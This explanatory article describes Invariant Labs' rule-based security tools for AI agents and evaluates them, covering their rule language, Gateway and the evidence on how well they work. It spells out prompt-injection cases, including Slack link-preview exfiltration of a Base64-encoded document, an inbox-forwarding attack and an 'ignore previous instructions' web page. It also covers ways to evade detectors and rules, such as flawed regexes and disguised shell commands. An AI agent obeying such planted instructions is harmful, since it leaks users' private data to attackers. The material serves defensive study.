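# Invariant Labs' Analyzer, Guardrails and Explorer: rule-based security for AI agents

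## What are Analyzer, Guardrails and Explorer, and what were they built to prevent?

Invariant Analyzer, Invariant Guardrails and Invariant Explorer are open-source tools for checking what AI agents do. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, for example to read email, browse the web or run code. Analyzer (2024) scans records of an agent's behaviour for patterns that a developer's written rules forbid. Guardrails (2025) applies the same kind of rule while an agent is running and can stop an action before it happens. Explorer (2024) displays the records so that people can read, search and comment on them. Invariant Labs, a small Zurich company, built all three. The software-security firm Snyk bought the company in June 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities*, 2025).

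Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr, computer science professors at ETH Zurich, founded Invariant Labs in 2024 with three of their graduates, according to a news item on parsers.vc's *Invariant Labs* page. The company became an official ETH spin-off that August, as Marc Fischer announced in *ETH Spin-Off* (2024). Invariant Labs' *About* page lists Fischer as chief executive, Luca Beurer-Kellner as chief technology officer and the two professors as advisers.

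### A leak through a link preview

The company's first research paper, *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024), illustrates what the tools were for with an agent that can read spreadsheets and post to the workplace messaging service Slack. Its user asks for a Slack message summarising the five most negative comments in a sheet of customer feedback. The agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to run a tool with given arguments, and each tool returns its data as a tool output. The ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs is the agent's trace. In this trace, the agent reads the sheet, has GPT-4 summarise it and sends the summary to the user.

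The agent reads an internal document and writes only to the person who asked. But the feedback comes from outside, and an attacker can fill in the form like any other customer. The attacker writes a comment telling the agent to include a link to the attacker's server in the summary. The link must end with a copy of the whole document in Base64, an encoding that turns arbitrary data into plain letters, digits and a few symbols. This is a prompt injection: text planted in data the agent reads, which the agent follows as if it were an instruction.

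If the agent complies, it sends its message only to the rightful user, but Slack's link preview leaks the document. By default, Slack shows a preview of any page a message links to, and the user's Slack program has to request the page to build it. That request sends the full address, which contains the encoded document, to the attacker's server. The server logs the address, and the attacker decodes the text. The user does not have to click on anything. This is data leakage, in which private data reaches someone who should not have it, in this case through an agent's tool call.

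Invariant tested this attack on real products. The researchers put an injection in a spreadsheet, set up a small program on Cloudflare's servers to log incoming requests, ran the agents, and found the document's contents in their logs. The attack worked in two widely used agent systems, whose providers acknowledged the problem and fixed it after Invariant reported it. Neither the paper nor the company's plainer blog post about it, Invariant Labs' *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024), names the two systems or says how often the attack succeeded, so the result shows that the vulnerability existed but gives little indication of how reliably an attacker could have exploited it. According to the blog post, people had known for some time that link previews were dangerous in this setting, and the paper credits earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

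The company did claim that its remedy was new. Most defences of the time used a better system prompt or further training to help the model resist planted instructions, or put a separate classifier in front of it to detect them. Balunović and colleagues objected that all of these depend in some way on recognising the planted instructions, which an attacker can always rephrase. They proposed restricting the agent's sequence of actions instead. For the Slack case, their rule raises an error whenever the agent has read from Google Sheets or Google Docs and then tries to send a Slack message with link previews on, whatever the file says. The rule therefore also blocks harmless summaries, unless the agent sends them with previews off.

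### The other failures on the list

The Slack case is one of several examples Invariant used to explain its work. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Security Analyzer*, the earliest description of Analyzer in its code repository, lists data leaks, prompt injections and unsafe code execution as the threats to look for. In its leading example, a user asks an email assistant to answer a message from Peter. The inbox also contains a message in which an attacker tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions, and the agent emails the contents of the inbox to the attacker. A suitable rule would flag any email to someone other than Peter once the agent has looked at the inbox.

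Coding agents bring a different risk because they can run the code they write. Such an agent might open an untrusted web page to read documentation, follow instructions hidden there and run code that accesses the computer's operating system. The repository cites a vulnerability published in 2023 in agents built with LangChain, a popular programming framework, as proof that this kind of thing happens. The 2024 paper adds the case of an agent that uploads a file to GitHub with a secret access key in it.

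Some of the listed failures need no attacker. In one example, a chat agent looks up company documents before it answers. Alice, an ordinary user, may see only public documents, while Bob, an administrator, may also see internal ones. The rule has to catch the agent when it retrieves an internal document for Alice. A later version of the same description, Invariant Labs' *Invariant Analyzer for AI Agent Traces*, also offers the tool for finding ordinary bugs. Coding agents of that period sometimes got stuck scrolling through a long file, and the page shows how to find traces in which the agent scrolls down three times.

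The product was also less strict about detection than the paper. From the beginning, Invariant advertised a library of built-in checkers in the repository, including one for prompt injections. Developers could write rules based only on the order of events, as in the Slack case, or rules based on a classifier's prediction about a piece of text. Many of Invariant's own examples combine the two. A rule that uses a classifier is only as dependable as that classifier, which matters for any claim about guarantees.

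### From Analyzer to Guardrails

Analyzer was public by 25 July 2024, when Invariant Labs presented the research in a blog post and linked to the open-source code. Explorer followed on 17 December 2024, together with Testing, a library for writing automatic tests of agents (Invariant Labs, *Releasing Explorer & Testing*, 2024). On 6 March 2025 the company released Gateway, a proxy that sits between an agent and its model and records the traffic (Invariant Labs, *Invariant Gateway*, 2025). Guardrails came in April 2025. Invariant Labs' announcement is undated, but a developer's blog post, *Contextual guardrails for agentic AI* (2025), gives the date as 17 April.

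Guardrails' code predates its introduction as a new product. In 2024, Balunović and colleagues gave the address of a repository named "invariant" for their analyzer. Beurer-Kellner's *Show HN* post, which announced Guardrails on the programmers' forum Hacker News, links to the same repository.

The downloadable package, which kept the name invariant-ai throughout, shows the same history. At version 0.2.0 its front page, Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Stack*, presents three projects: Testing, Explorer and Analyzer. By version 0.3.5 the front page has become Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails* and no longer presents Analyzer as a product, but programmers who use Guardrails directly must still import it from a module named `invariant.analyzer`. Both pages also give the same example, a rule against reading the inbox and then emailing an outsider, in nearly the same code.

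Analyzer could already stop an agent in the middle of a task. Its mid-2024 description included a monitor that checked each step as it happened and raised an error on a violation, but developers had to build the check into the agent's own program. By the time of Guardrails, Gateway could do the checking from outside, and adopting it took little more than changing the web address to which the agent sends its requests. Guardrails is therefore best understood as Analyzer's rule engine, developed further and moved to a place where it is easier to install. Evidence about how well Analyzer's rules work is also relevant to Guardrails, at least for rules of the same form.

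### Explorer, Testing and the benchmark registry

To write useful rules, developers need to know what an agent tends to do wrong, which they can learn by reading its traces. Raw traces are files in JSON, a text format for structured data, and can run to thousands of lines. Invariant Labs offered Explorer to make them easier to read. It shows the steps of a trace in order, so that a developer whose agent has failed at a task can find where it went wrong. The developer can also add notes, filter out irrelevant parts, and share the trace with colleagues, for instance by linking to it from a GitHub bug report.

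Invariant Labs' *Getting Started With Explorer* describes two ways to upload traces to a named dataset in Explorer. Gateway can upload them automatically as the agent runs, or a developer can send them with a few lines of code, which gives more control over their content. Invariant Labs' *Search* documents a fairly basic search function. Searching for a word finds every trace that contains it, regardless of capitalization. Filters narrow the results to traces with or without annotations, or to those whose attached data meet a condition, such as more than three tests passed. Another filter groups traces by the type of error that Analyzer found in them.

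Annotations are more exact than ordinary comments. Invariant Labs' *Annotations* specifies that each one has an address, such as `messages.0.content:5-10`, which identifies a range of characters in the first message of a trace. Both people and programs can write annotations, and a program can record its own name as the source. Analyzer reports rule violations with addresses of almost the same form, so a reader can go straight from a violation to the words that caused it. In one example, a rule forbids web results that mention France, and Analyzer reports the position of the word "France" in the offending result.

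Invariant Labs' testing library lets a developer state what a correct trace should look like, then checks whether a given trace fits. In an example from *Invariant testing*, a user asks about the weather in Paris and the agent replies with the weather in London. The test uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to extract place names from the reply, then checks that there is exactly one and that it is Paris. The first check passes, but the second fails with a report that the test expected "Paris" and got "London". The developer can push the result to Explorer, which marks the exact words at fault. Other checks measure how similar two texts are in spelling or meaning, or use a second model to judge the answer. These checks suit language models, whose wording varies, but a test that relies on a model can itself be wrong.

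Invariant also used Explorer to publish other people's traces. It launched a public registry with runs of a handful of agents on each of several well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench (software repair), Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) and WebArena (tasks on websites). Benchmark tables usually give only a score, but the registry also shows the agent's reasoning, its actions and the responses it got, so visitors can see how an agent failed. Invariant Labs' *Benchmarks* describes how outsiders could contribute. They uploaded their traces, entered the benchmark's name and their own figure for the agent's accuracy, made the dataset public and wrote to the company, which promised to review and verify the submission before listing it. *Benchmarks* does not explain what the verification involved.

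When Guardrails arrived, Explorer also became its control panel. Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Explorer* describes a tab where a user writes a new rule or adapts a suggested one, then chooses what happens when the rule is violated. "Block" refuses the request and returns an error, "Log" lets the request through and marks the violation in the trace, and "Paused" temporarily switches the rule off. Logging is a sensible way to try out a rule, because it shows how often the rule would interfere with legitimate work before anyone depends on it. Changes reach Gateway within seconds, without any update to the agent. Violations are highlighted in the recorded traces, down to the character, and team members can discuss them there and refine the rule.

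### Open code and hosted services

The code for these tools was open. As of November 2025, Invariant Labs' GitHub page listed the invariant repository, which holds Guardrails and previously held Analyzer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with Explorer, Gateway and Testing. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the legal notices.

Invariant ran hosted versions alongside the code, and its instructions often started with those. A developer could sign in to a managed Explorer with a GitHub account and send an agent's traffic through a hosted Gateway. The Guardrails package could evaluate rules entirely on the user's machine or, with an access key, send them to Invariant's servers. Customers could also run Gateway on their own premises, which Invariant recommended for sensitive data.

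Explorer was the exception to this free choice. Anyone could start their own copy with a single command, and Invariant Labs' *Self-Host Explorer* presents this as a way to keep traces private. But the same page advises against self-hosting for production use and directs teams that want a shared Explorer to the managed service. The company also offered private cloud deployments on request. If a team used the standard managed service, the full record of what its agents had read and written, including private emails and documents, would be stored on Invariant's servers.

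## How does a rule stop an agent's action?

An Invariant rule describes a pattern of events that must not appear in a trace. When an agent proposes a tool call, the software adds the call to the trace so far and looks for the pattern. If the software finds the pattern, it raises an error and the tool does not run.

### What counts as a match

Balunović and colleagues define a trace as a sequence of events *t* = (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ). Each event is a user message, an agent message, a tool call or a tool output. The output comes only after the tool has run, so software can intervene between the call and the output.

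A rule is a pair (*V*, *C*), where *V* is a set of variables that stand for events and *C* is a set of conditions on them. An assignment *f* picks an event from the trace for each variable. The rule fires if at least one assignment satisfies every condition:

*c*(*f*(*v*₁), …, *f*(*v*ₖ)) = 1 for all *c* in *C*

The analyzer checks every rule in the policy, the set of rules the developer supplied, and collects an error message for each rule that fires. If there are no errors, the agent counts as secure, but only in the sense that it has broken none of the written rules, and it may do anything those rules don't cover.

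A condition can simply compare a tool's name with a fixed word. Developers can join conditions with "and" and "or", or write one as a Python function that returns true or false. Many of Invariant's rules also use the flow operator, `->`. The condition `a -> b` is true if event *a* comes before event *b*, even if other events come between them.

The arrow is based on information flow analysis, a technique for checking whether an ordinary program can pass private data to an untrusted destination. An agent's model normally sees everything earlier in its conversation, so anything the agent has read could influence what it does next. The arrow checks only the order of events, not whether data moved from one to the other. Guardrails also has a stricter arrow, `~>`, which Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails* defines as requiring *b* to come immediately after *a*. It suits pairs such as a tool call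 and its output.

Invariant Labs says that Python, Datalog and Rego influenced its rule language. Python supplied most of the syntax. Datalog is a decades-old query language, and Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a tool for enforcing policies in cloud systems. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, Rego extends Datalog to structured documents such as JSON, and its queries can list the data that violate a policy. Invariant's rules work similarly. The developer describes a violation, and the engine searches a trace for events that match.

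The definition also explains what the company meant by a formal guarantee. Suppose a forbidden pattern ends with a tool call. When the agent proposes that call, all the other events in the pattern are already in the trace, so a check at that moment finds the match and the tool never runs. This holds whatever text the agent has read, as long as every tool call goes through the check and no condition depends on a model's reading of the text. If a pattern ends with a tool output, the tool has already run, and the check can only keep the output from going any further.

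### One rule, step by step

On the front page of the Guardrails package, Invariant Labs gives a short example that shows the whole process. This version renames the variables:

```
raise "Don't use send_email after get_website" if:
    (page: ToolOutput) -> (mail: ToolCall)
    page is tool:get_website
    prompt_injection(page.content, threshold=0.7)
    mail is tool:send_email
```

The text in quotation marks is the error message. The next line introduces two variables and requires `page` to come before `mail`. The remaining lines are further conditions, and all of them must be true. The trace contains four relevant events:

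- *t*₁: the user asks the agent to check a web address.
- *t*₂: the agent calls `get_website`.
- *t*₃: the tool returns the page, which tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send an email with the subject "Hacked!"
- *t*₄: the agent calls `send_email` with that subject.

The variable `page` must be a tool output, so it can only be *t*₃. `mail` must be a tool call, so it can be *t*₂ or *t*₄. The pair (*t*₃, *t*₂) fails because the output comes after the call. The pair (*t*₃, *t*₄) has the right order and meets the other conditions. The output carries the identifier of the call that produced it, which shows that it came from `get_website`. The classifier flags the page as a prompt injection, and *t*₄ is a call to `send_email`. The analysis therefore returns one error.

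The error message is stricter than the rule, which allows the agent to send email after visiting a website unless the classifier flags the page. Deleting the `prompt_injection` line would make the rule match its message. The result for this trace would be the same, but an attacker could no longer get past the rule by rewording the instruction until the classifier misses it.

The shorter rule also blocks every email the agent tries to send after reading any website, even when the user asked it to look up a train time and email it to a colleague. This continues for as long as the page remains in the trace, because each later email forms a new matching pair with *t*₃. The original rule has the same lasting effect, but only after the classifier flags a page.

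Developers can narrow a rule without using a classifier by matching the arguments of a tool call. A pattern such as `send_email({to: "alice@mail.com"})` matches one recipient, and a regular expression (a compact description of a text pattern) can match every address outside the company. Adding that regular expression to the shorter rule would let the agent email colleagues but not outsiders after reading a website. A rule can also compare two events. In an example from Invariant Labs, the agent retrieves an email and may then write only to its sender. The rule copies the sender's address from the tool output and fires if a later email goes to a different address.

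Some rules count events. In Invariant Labs' *Reference for Rule Writing*, one rule fires when an agent has asked for at least three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which often cost money to run. In the example trace, the agent makes one such call in its first reply and two in its next, so the rule fires only because it counts across both replies. A similar rule fires when an agent repeatedly checks a server's status. Developers could write these rules by chaining several variables together with arrows, but a counting function makes them shorter.

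### Detectors

A detector is a function that a rule can call to recognise a type of content. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Security* distinguishes between deterministic and fuzzy rules, and the difference often depends on which detectors a rule uses.

The code detectors analyse an agent's code before it runs. `python_code` parses Python and lists the modules it imports and the functions it calls, so a rule can forbid `eval`, a function that executes text as code. Developers can also check Python or bash, the language of the Unix command line, with Semgrep, an open-source program that searches code for dangerous patterns. In one of Invariant's examples, Semgrep flags a command that downloads a script from the web and runs it immediately.

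Another detector, `unicode`, finds characters by type, including invisible ones. Balunović and colleagues point to a class of prompt injections, written in hidden characters, that earlier classifiers had not seen in training. Because `unicode` checks the characters themselves, its result does not depend on what the hidden message says.

Analyzer relied on Presidio, an open-source library from Microsoft, to detect personal data. The detector can look for every type of personal data it supports or for only one, such as credit card numbers. The secrets detector returns the type of credential it has found. Invariant Labs lists four types: GitHub tokens, AWS access keys, Azure storage keys and Slack tokens. Credentials often have a recognisable format, so pattern matching suits them well. In the 2024 paper's example, a regular expression looks for text beginning with "sk-", as OpenAI's keys do.

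The prompt injection detector is a classifier. The Guardrails documentation calls it "only a heuristic" and advises developers to also control data flows and limit what tools can do. Moderation uses one of two models, from KoalaAI or OpenAI, to score text for hateful or otherwise harmful content. The default threshold is 0.5, and developers can set a different one for a specific category, such as threatening hate speech.

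A rule checks an image by extracting its text with Tesseract, an open-source program, and passing the text to another detector. An injection hidden in a screenshot therefore goes undetected if either step fails. Developers can also write a rule that sends a yes-or-no question to a general language model, GPT-4o by default, and fires if the answer is yes. The documentation warns that this is slow.

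### From scanning records to blocking actions

Analyzer's offline scan checked recorded traces, so it could not prevent the actions in them, but it let developers test a new rule on old traces.

Developers could use Analyzer's Monitor to stop an action. Most agents run in a loop in which a program sends the conversation to the model, receives a reply, runs any tools the reply requests, adds the outputs to the conversation and starts again. Developers put a Monitor check in this loop, after the model's reply and before the tools ran.

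In the later version that Invariant Labs describes, the check takes a list of past events and a list of pending events, which the agent is trying to bring about. The program adds the model's reply to the conversation only if the reply passes. It can then check the tool outputs as pending events before anyone sees them.

A violation raises an exception, which interrupts the program before the tool call goes ahead. The developer can then have the program drop the call or end the session. Invariant Labs also suggests returning the error to the agent as feedback or asking a person to confirm the action. For agents built with LangChain, Invariant Labs supplied a component that ran the checks. Handlers that resolve violations automatically were still experimental in 2024.

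The Monitor's protection depended on developers putting the checks in the right places in the agent's code. With Gateway, they only have to add an Invariant key and change the base URL, the address where the agent sends its model requests. Each request includes the conversation so far, so Gateway receives the trace as part of the agent's normal operation.

Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Gateway* describes how Gateway handles a request. In the website example, after the agent has fetched the page, its program sends the conversation to Gateway to get the model's next step. Gateway checks the conversation against the rules, finds no email after the page, and passes the request to the provider's model. The model replies with a call to `send_email`. Gateway applies the rules again, this time to the reply as well, and finds the forbidden sequence of a page fetch followed by an email.

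Gateway then returns an HTTP error, the standard signal that a web request has failed, instead of the model's reply. The agent's program never receives the tool call, so it can't run it. The error contains the rule, its message and the position of the offending text in the conversation. The program has to handle the error, or the agent may stop in the middle of its task.

Gateway withholds the whole reply, so if a model requests one email to a forbidden address and another to a permitted one, neither is sent. Because Gateway sits between the agent and the model, it receives a tool's output only when the agent's program passes it on to the model, after the tool has run. A rule against personal data in tool outputs can therefore keep the data from the model, but it cannot stop the tool from fetching the data.

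Gateway can also sit between an agent and its tools when they use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An agent's settings often contain a command that starts an MCP server, the program that provides the tools. The user replaces this command with one that starts Gateway and gives it the original command to run. Calls to the server and its responses then pass through Gateway, which checks them against the rules. Invariant Labs' *Proxying with mcp-scan proxy* describes a related command that uses Gateway to intercept all MCP traffic on a user's machine while the command is running.

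Developers can supply rules for model traffic in a header, a labelled field sent with each request. This is convenient for testing, but the agent's own program must then send the rules every time. Rules set in Explorer stay outside the program, so a security team can restrict an agent whose code it does not control. MCP rules can only be set in Explorer.

Checking everything twice could slow an agent down, especially if the rules use classifiers. Invariant Labs says Gateway avoids much of this delay by doing some of the checking while the model writes its reply. In the website example, Gateway could run the classifier on the page during that time and then only check whether the reply contains an email. Invariant gives no timings to show how much this saves. If Gateway checks the conversation while the model is working on it, text that a rule forbids the model to read may reach the provider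 before the check finishes.

### Local checks and hosted services

In the Guardrails package, `LocalPolicy` evaluates rules on the programmer's machine, while `Policy` evaluates them through Invariant's hosted Guardrails API. `Policy` therefore sends Invariant the rules and the agent's trace, including its messages, tool arguments and tool outputs. `LocalPolicy` also sends data off the machine if a rule calls an outside model, such as GPT-4o or OpenAI's moderation service.

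Invariant's separate scanner for MCP servers, which looks for dangerous tool descriptions, sends the company less data. Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan* states that the scanner shares tool names and descriptions.

The hosted Gateway receives all the traffic and the customer's key for the model provider, which it needs to forward requests. For two coding agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent, Invariant Labs tells users to join the provider's key and the Invariant key into one string. Gateway separates them and sends the provider's key to OpenAI or Anthropic. Customers therefore have to trust Invariant with access to their model accounts as well as the contents of their agents' work.

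Customers avoided only some of this by running Gateway themselves, which Sarkar, Wei and Beurer-Kellner suggested for sensitive data when they announced it. Invariant's ready-made version for self-hosting uploads traces to the company's public Explorer service by default. To keep the records in-house, an operator also has to run a private copy of Explorer and set Gateway to use it. According to the MCP instructions, a locally run Gateway uses the Invariant key both to upload traces and to apply the rules, which suggests that the default setup also relied on Invariant's servers for the checks.

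## How well do the rules protect against prompt injection and data leakage?

Balunović and colleagues promised more than the makers of other defences did in 2024. They wrote that when their analyzer approves an action, it gives a "formal guarantee that none of the rules specified in the policy are violated", and they compared this to the guarantees that program analysis can give for ordinary software. The guarantee covers only the written rules and what the trace records, so an agent can still leak data if the rules describe the wrong actions or the trace is missing something important.

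### What the guarantee covers

The Slack rule shows how narrow the guarantee is. It blocks messages with link previews on, but the attacker can still influence what the agent writes. The agent may send the user a false summary without breaking the rule, or a summary containing the attacker's link with previews off. If the user clicks that link, the encoded document reaches the attacker's server.

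*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states two conditions for the guarantee of its rule-based monitor, FORGE. The monitor must intercept every action the policy covers before it takes effect, and the facts it checks must accurately describe what happened. Both conditions also apply to Invariant's tools. For example, if an agent runs code that opens its own network connection, Gateway can check the call that runs the code but not the connection.

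The 2024 paper by Balunović and colleagues defines when a rule applies, but it doesn't prove that the software follows the definition. It also leaves agents that work in teams or in parallel branches to future work. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system whose checker is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proves that the checker's decisions agree with a separate mathematical definition of the policy.

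Rules that use detectors have a further limit, which Ray (2026) analyses mathematically in *What Can Be Enforced?*. A check before each action can enforce a policy exactly only if every violation shows up at some definite point in the trace. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails this test, because nobody can know when a payment is made whether the confirmation will come. The result also assumes that the information the check relies on is correct. Ray's example of a question that can't be answered reliably is whether an email contains personal data. For a single decision of this kind, any given rate of missed violations comes with a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions, which only better information can lower.

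The effect of a detector's errors depends partly on where it looks. In the Guardrails announcement, Invariant Labs gives a rule that blocks emails to outsiders once any tool output has contained personal data. The detector reads the tool output, not the email, so the rule still applies if an attacker has the agent encode the data in Base64, as happened in the Slack attack. A rule that searched the outgoing email would have to recognise the encoded data.

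### The evidence in the 2024 paper

The only experiment with numbers in the 2024 paper tests a rival approach. Balunović and colleagues took a prompt injection detector from the security company Protect AI and ran it on five customer comments like those in the Slack case:

| Comment | Detector's label | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise that mentions the customer's own token | Injection | 0.9914 | False alarm |
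| A short complaint | Safe | 1.0000 | Correct |
| Praise that compares the product with another website | Safe | 1.0000 | Correct |
| Praise that asks for a link containing the first customer's token | Safe | 0.5896 | Missed injection |
| Another short complaint | Safe | 1.0000 | Correct |

The score measures how strongly the detector favours the label it chose. If the scores for the two labels add up to one, as they usually do, the missed injection scored about 0.41 as an injection. A user who set the alarm threshold at 0.4 would have caught it, but almost no threshold would have prevented the false alarm. Balunović and colleagues concluded that detection is "highly unreliable". Five comments are enough to show that an attacker can get past this detector, but too few to estimate how often.

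Larger tests support their concern. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports that version 2 of its detector catches 99.74% of injections in data it was not trained on. Mozilla.ai tested the same version on thousands of injections for *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, and the detector caught 58% of those in emails and 4% of those in tables. PIGuard, a rival detector, caught 96% and 94%, respectively.

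Even a good detector can fail once an attacker adapts to it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite injections over six rounds, based only on how often each version had succeeded. Against an agent that used GPT-4o-mini and the detector PIGuard, these injections succeeded 28.0% of the time, compared with 0% for a standard attack. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill to which the attacker had added a notice that the payment destination had changed. The notice contained no obvious command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

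These results are further reason not to rely on detection, which Invariant's documentation describes as only a heuristic. The same applies to rules that depend on a detector, such as Invariant Labs' `get_website` example.

For the analyzer, Balunović and colleagues offer four short case studies: the Slack leak, a secret key uploaded to GitHub, dangerous code run after a visit to a website, and an email sent after reading personal data. For each, they print a rule and explain what it should catch. They don't report how many attacks the rules stopped or how many harmless tasks they would have blocked. AgentDojo, a suitable benchmark released the same year, gives an agent everyday tasks, such as banking and travel booking, and plants injections in the data the agent reads. Four of AgentDojo's six authors, Balunović, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Tramèr, worked at Invariant or advised it, but the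 analyzer paper includes no results on the benchmark.

### Errors in the example rules

A guarantee about written rules is worth only as much as the rules, and several of Invariant's published examples contain mistakes. The most prominent appears in the Guardrails announcement and was still the first example on the package's front page at version 0.3.5. The rule should stop an agent from emailing an outsider after it has read the inbox, and it identifies outsiders with this pattern:

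```
.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*
```

In a regular expression, square brackets match a single character, and `^` at the start of the brackets means "none of these". The pattern therefore checks only the first character after the @ sign, and it matches unless that character is a full stop, a dollar sign or one of the nine different letters in "ourcompany". The rule fires for an address at gmail.com because "g" is not one of those characters, but it lets through addresses at yahoo.com, outlook.com and attacker.com. An attacker who knows the rule can evade it by using a domain that begins with one of the nine letters.

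The same announcement contains a better pattern in another rule:

```
^(?!.*@ourcompany.com$).*$
```

This matches any text that doesn't end in the company's address, so it separates colleagues from outsiders when an email has one recipient. If the email tool accepts several recipients in one line of text, an attacker's address followed by a colleague's would get through.

The Guardrails documentation opens with a different version of the rule, which allows any recipient that matches `.*@company.com`. The `match` function only checks that the beginning of the text fits the pattern, so the rule also allows an address at company.com.evil.net.

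Two rules in the 2024 paper do the reverse of what its text describes. One is meant to stop an agent from running code that uses pickle, a Python storage format that can carry malicious code, after a visit to a potentially unsafe website. It identifies such websites with the pattern `^trusted.com/.*`. Outside square brackets, `^` marks the start of the address, so the rule fires only after a visit to trusted.com, and only if the agent leaves out the "https://".

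The other reversed rule concerns documents with personal data. After reading one, the agent should be able to email only the document's owner. But the last condition is `output.owner == call.recipient`, so the rule fires when the recipient is the owner and allows emails to anyone else. Changing `==` to `!=` would fix this. The printed rule also has no arrow, so it doesn't check that the agent read the document before sending the email.

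The paper's rule against uploading secret keys also uses `match`, here to look for text that fits the pattern `sk-.*`. If `match` worked in 2024 as the Guardrails documentation describes, the rule would find a key only at the very beginning of a file. In one of the documentation's own examples, the error message is that emails may be sent only to Peter, but the rule fires on any message that contains the name Peter, Alice or John.

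These are teaching examples, and there is no evidence that anyone lost data because of them. But people who knew the language well wrote them, so customers writing their own rules could easily make similar mistakes. The guarantee does not protect against such mistakes, because the engine enforces a reversed rule as exactly as a correct one, and a trace without errors looks the same either way. Testing each rule on one trace it should block and one it should allow would have exposed most of them.

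### Order and dependence

Even a correct rule can block harmless work, because the arrow `->` means only that one event comes after another, not that the second depends on the first. Suppose a rule forbids emailing outsiders after reading the inbox. If an agent reads its user's inbox and the user then asks it to email a restaurant to book a table, the rule blocks that email even if it uses nothing from the inbox.

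Invariant's approach accepts this so that the software doesn't have to recognise attacks. To let the booking through safely, the software would have to establish that no message in the inbox had influenced it. That is difficult, so the rule treats everything the agent has read as a possible influence.

FORGE records dependence explicitly, but it makes much the same assumption. Its graph links each model reply to every message the model received. With one agent in one continuous conversation, the same kind of rule would therefore block the restaurant booking in FORGE too. The graph helps more when several agents work at once, because one agent's work may come before another's without influencing it.

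Rules that check the order of events can also miss an influence from outside the recorded trace. Suppose one agent reads a malicious web page and saves a note from it to shared memory, and another agent later reads the note and sends an email. The second agent's trace contains the note but not the web page, so a rule about web pages would not match. Palumbo and colleagues examined a related privacy problem in OpenClaw, a personal agent framework in which shared memory can carry information between agents that should be kept apart. An Invariant user could write a rule that treats everything read from memory as untrusted, but it would block harmless work even more often.

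Long conversations can create a similar gap. Some agent programs replace old messages with a summary to save space. If the check receives only the shortened conversation, the tool output that would trigger a rule may be missing, even though it influenced the summary.

### Other researchers' assessments

Palumbo and colleagues compare FORGE with six other systems, including Invariant Guardrails. They credit Guardrails with an expressive rule language and deterministic enforcement, which they define as enforcement that malicious input cannot bypass. They also mark it as lacking recursive rules, which can follow a chain of influences of any length, and as unable to reason about causal dependence or track influence between agents.

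The missing features matter mainly for teams of agents. Events in a single trace happen in order, so one arrow can connect the first and last events in a chain of any length. But rules that use a classifier get too much credit for deterministic enforcement, because an attacker can fool the classifier.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) is more critical. It describes Invariant's guardrails as text matching that is defeated by simple disguises and cannot reason about sequences of actions. The criticism about disguises is fair for some rules. In Yang's example, a shell command stores "rm" in a variable and then uses the variable to delete files, so a rule that looks for the usual deletion command would miss it. The criticism about sequences is wrong, because the arrow in Invariant's rules matches sequences. Yang's system detects seven predefined chains of actions. One is reading a file of secrets, encoding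 it and sending it to a server, which an Invariant rule could describe with two arrows.

By contrast, *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) praises Invariant for "deep semantic analysis of interaction traces" and for rules that developers can add without changing the application. Its account closely follows Invariant's own description of the product.

None of these researchers measured how well Invariant's rules work. No published independent test of Guardrails appears to report how many attacks it stops or how much useful work it blocks.

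### Results from comparable systems

Tests of other rule-based systems suggest the possible range of results, though they don't measure Guardrails directly. In a small test, the closest to Invariant's approach, Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce a "toxic flow" policy, citing Invariant for the idea. The policy blocks an email to an outsider if the agent has read both untrusted content and sensitive data. Without the policy, an agent with only a written instruction not to leak data sent secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. With it, the agent leaked nothing in five trials and still completed the harmless task each time.

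Larger benchmarks show that security can have much greater drawbacks. Each pair of figures in the table below gives the result without the system's rules, then with them. The models and attacks differ between rows, so the results can't be used to rank the systems.

| System and policy | Benchmark | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, broad information-flow policy | AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
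| FORGE, narrower provenance policy | AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| Progent, GPT-4o-mini agent | AgentDojo, three of its four areas | 52.4% → 7.7% | 66.7% → 63.2% |
| Progent, GPT-4o-mini agent | AgentDyn | 59.1% → 12.7% | 46.7% → 6.7% |
| LeanGuard, read-only policy | DTap, injections in tool data | 22.3% → 3.8% | 53.1% → 12.5% |

FORGE's broad policy forbids consequential actions once untrusted content has entered the agent's conversation, which is close to an Invariant rule that uses an arrow and no detector. Under this policy, the number of tasks the agent completed fell by more than half. A narrower policy, which checks whether the user asked for the action and where details such as the recipient came from, recovered much of the lost work with almost the same security. Both policies ran on the same engine, so the difference came from the rules.

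Unlike Invariant, Progent has a language model write a policy for each task and update it as the agent works. Ma and colleagues tested Progent with five models on AgentDojo and found that their adaptive attacks succeeded 0.5% to 7.7% of the time, while the task completion rate fell by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, the agent could complete almost no tasks with Progent.

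Such tasks are hard for any system that restricts actions in advance. If a user tells an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the legitimate instructions come from the same kind of source as an attack, so a rule against acting on web content would block the task. For the altered bill, a list of approved accounts would stop the payment to the attacker, but also the first payment to any honest new supplier.

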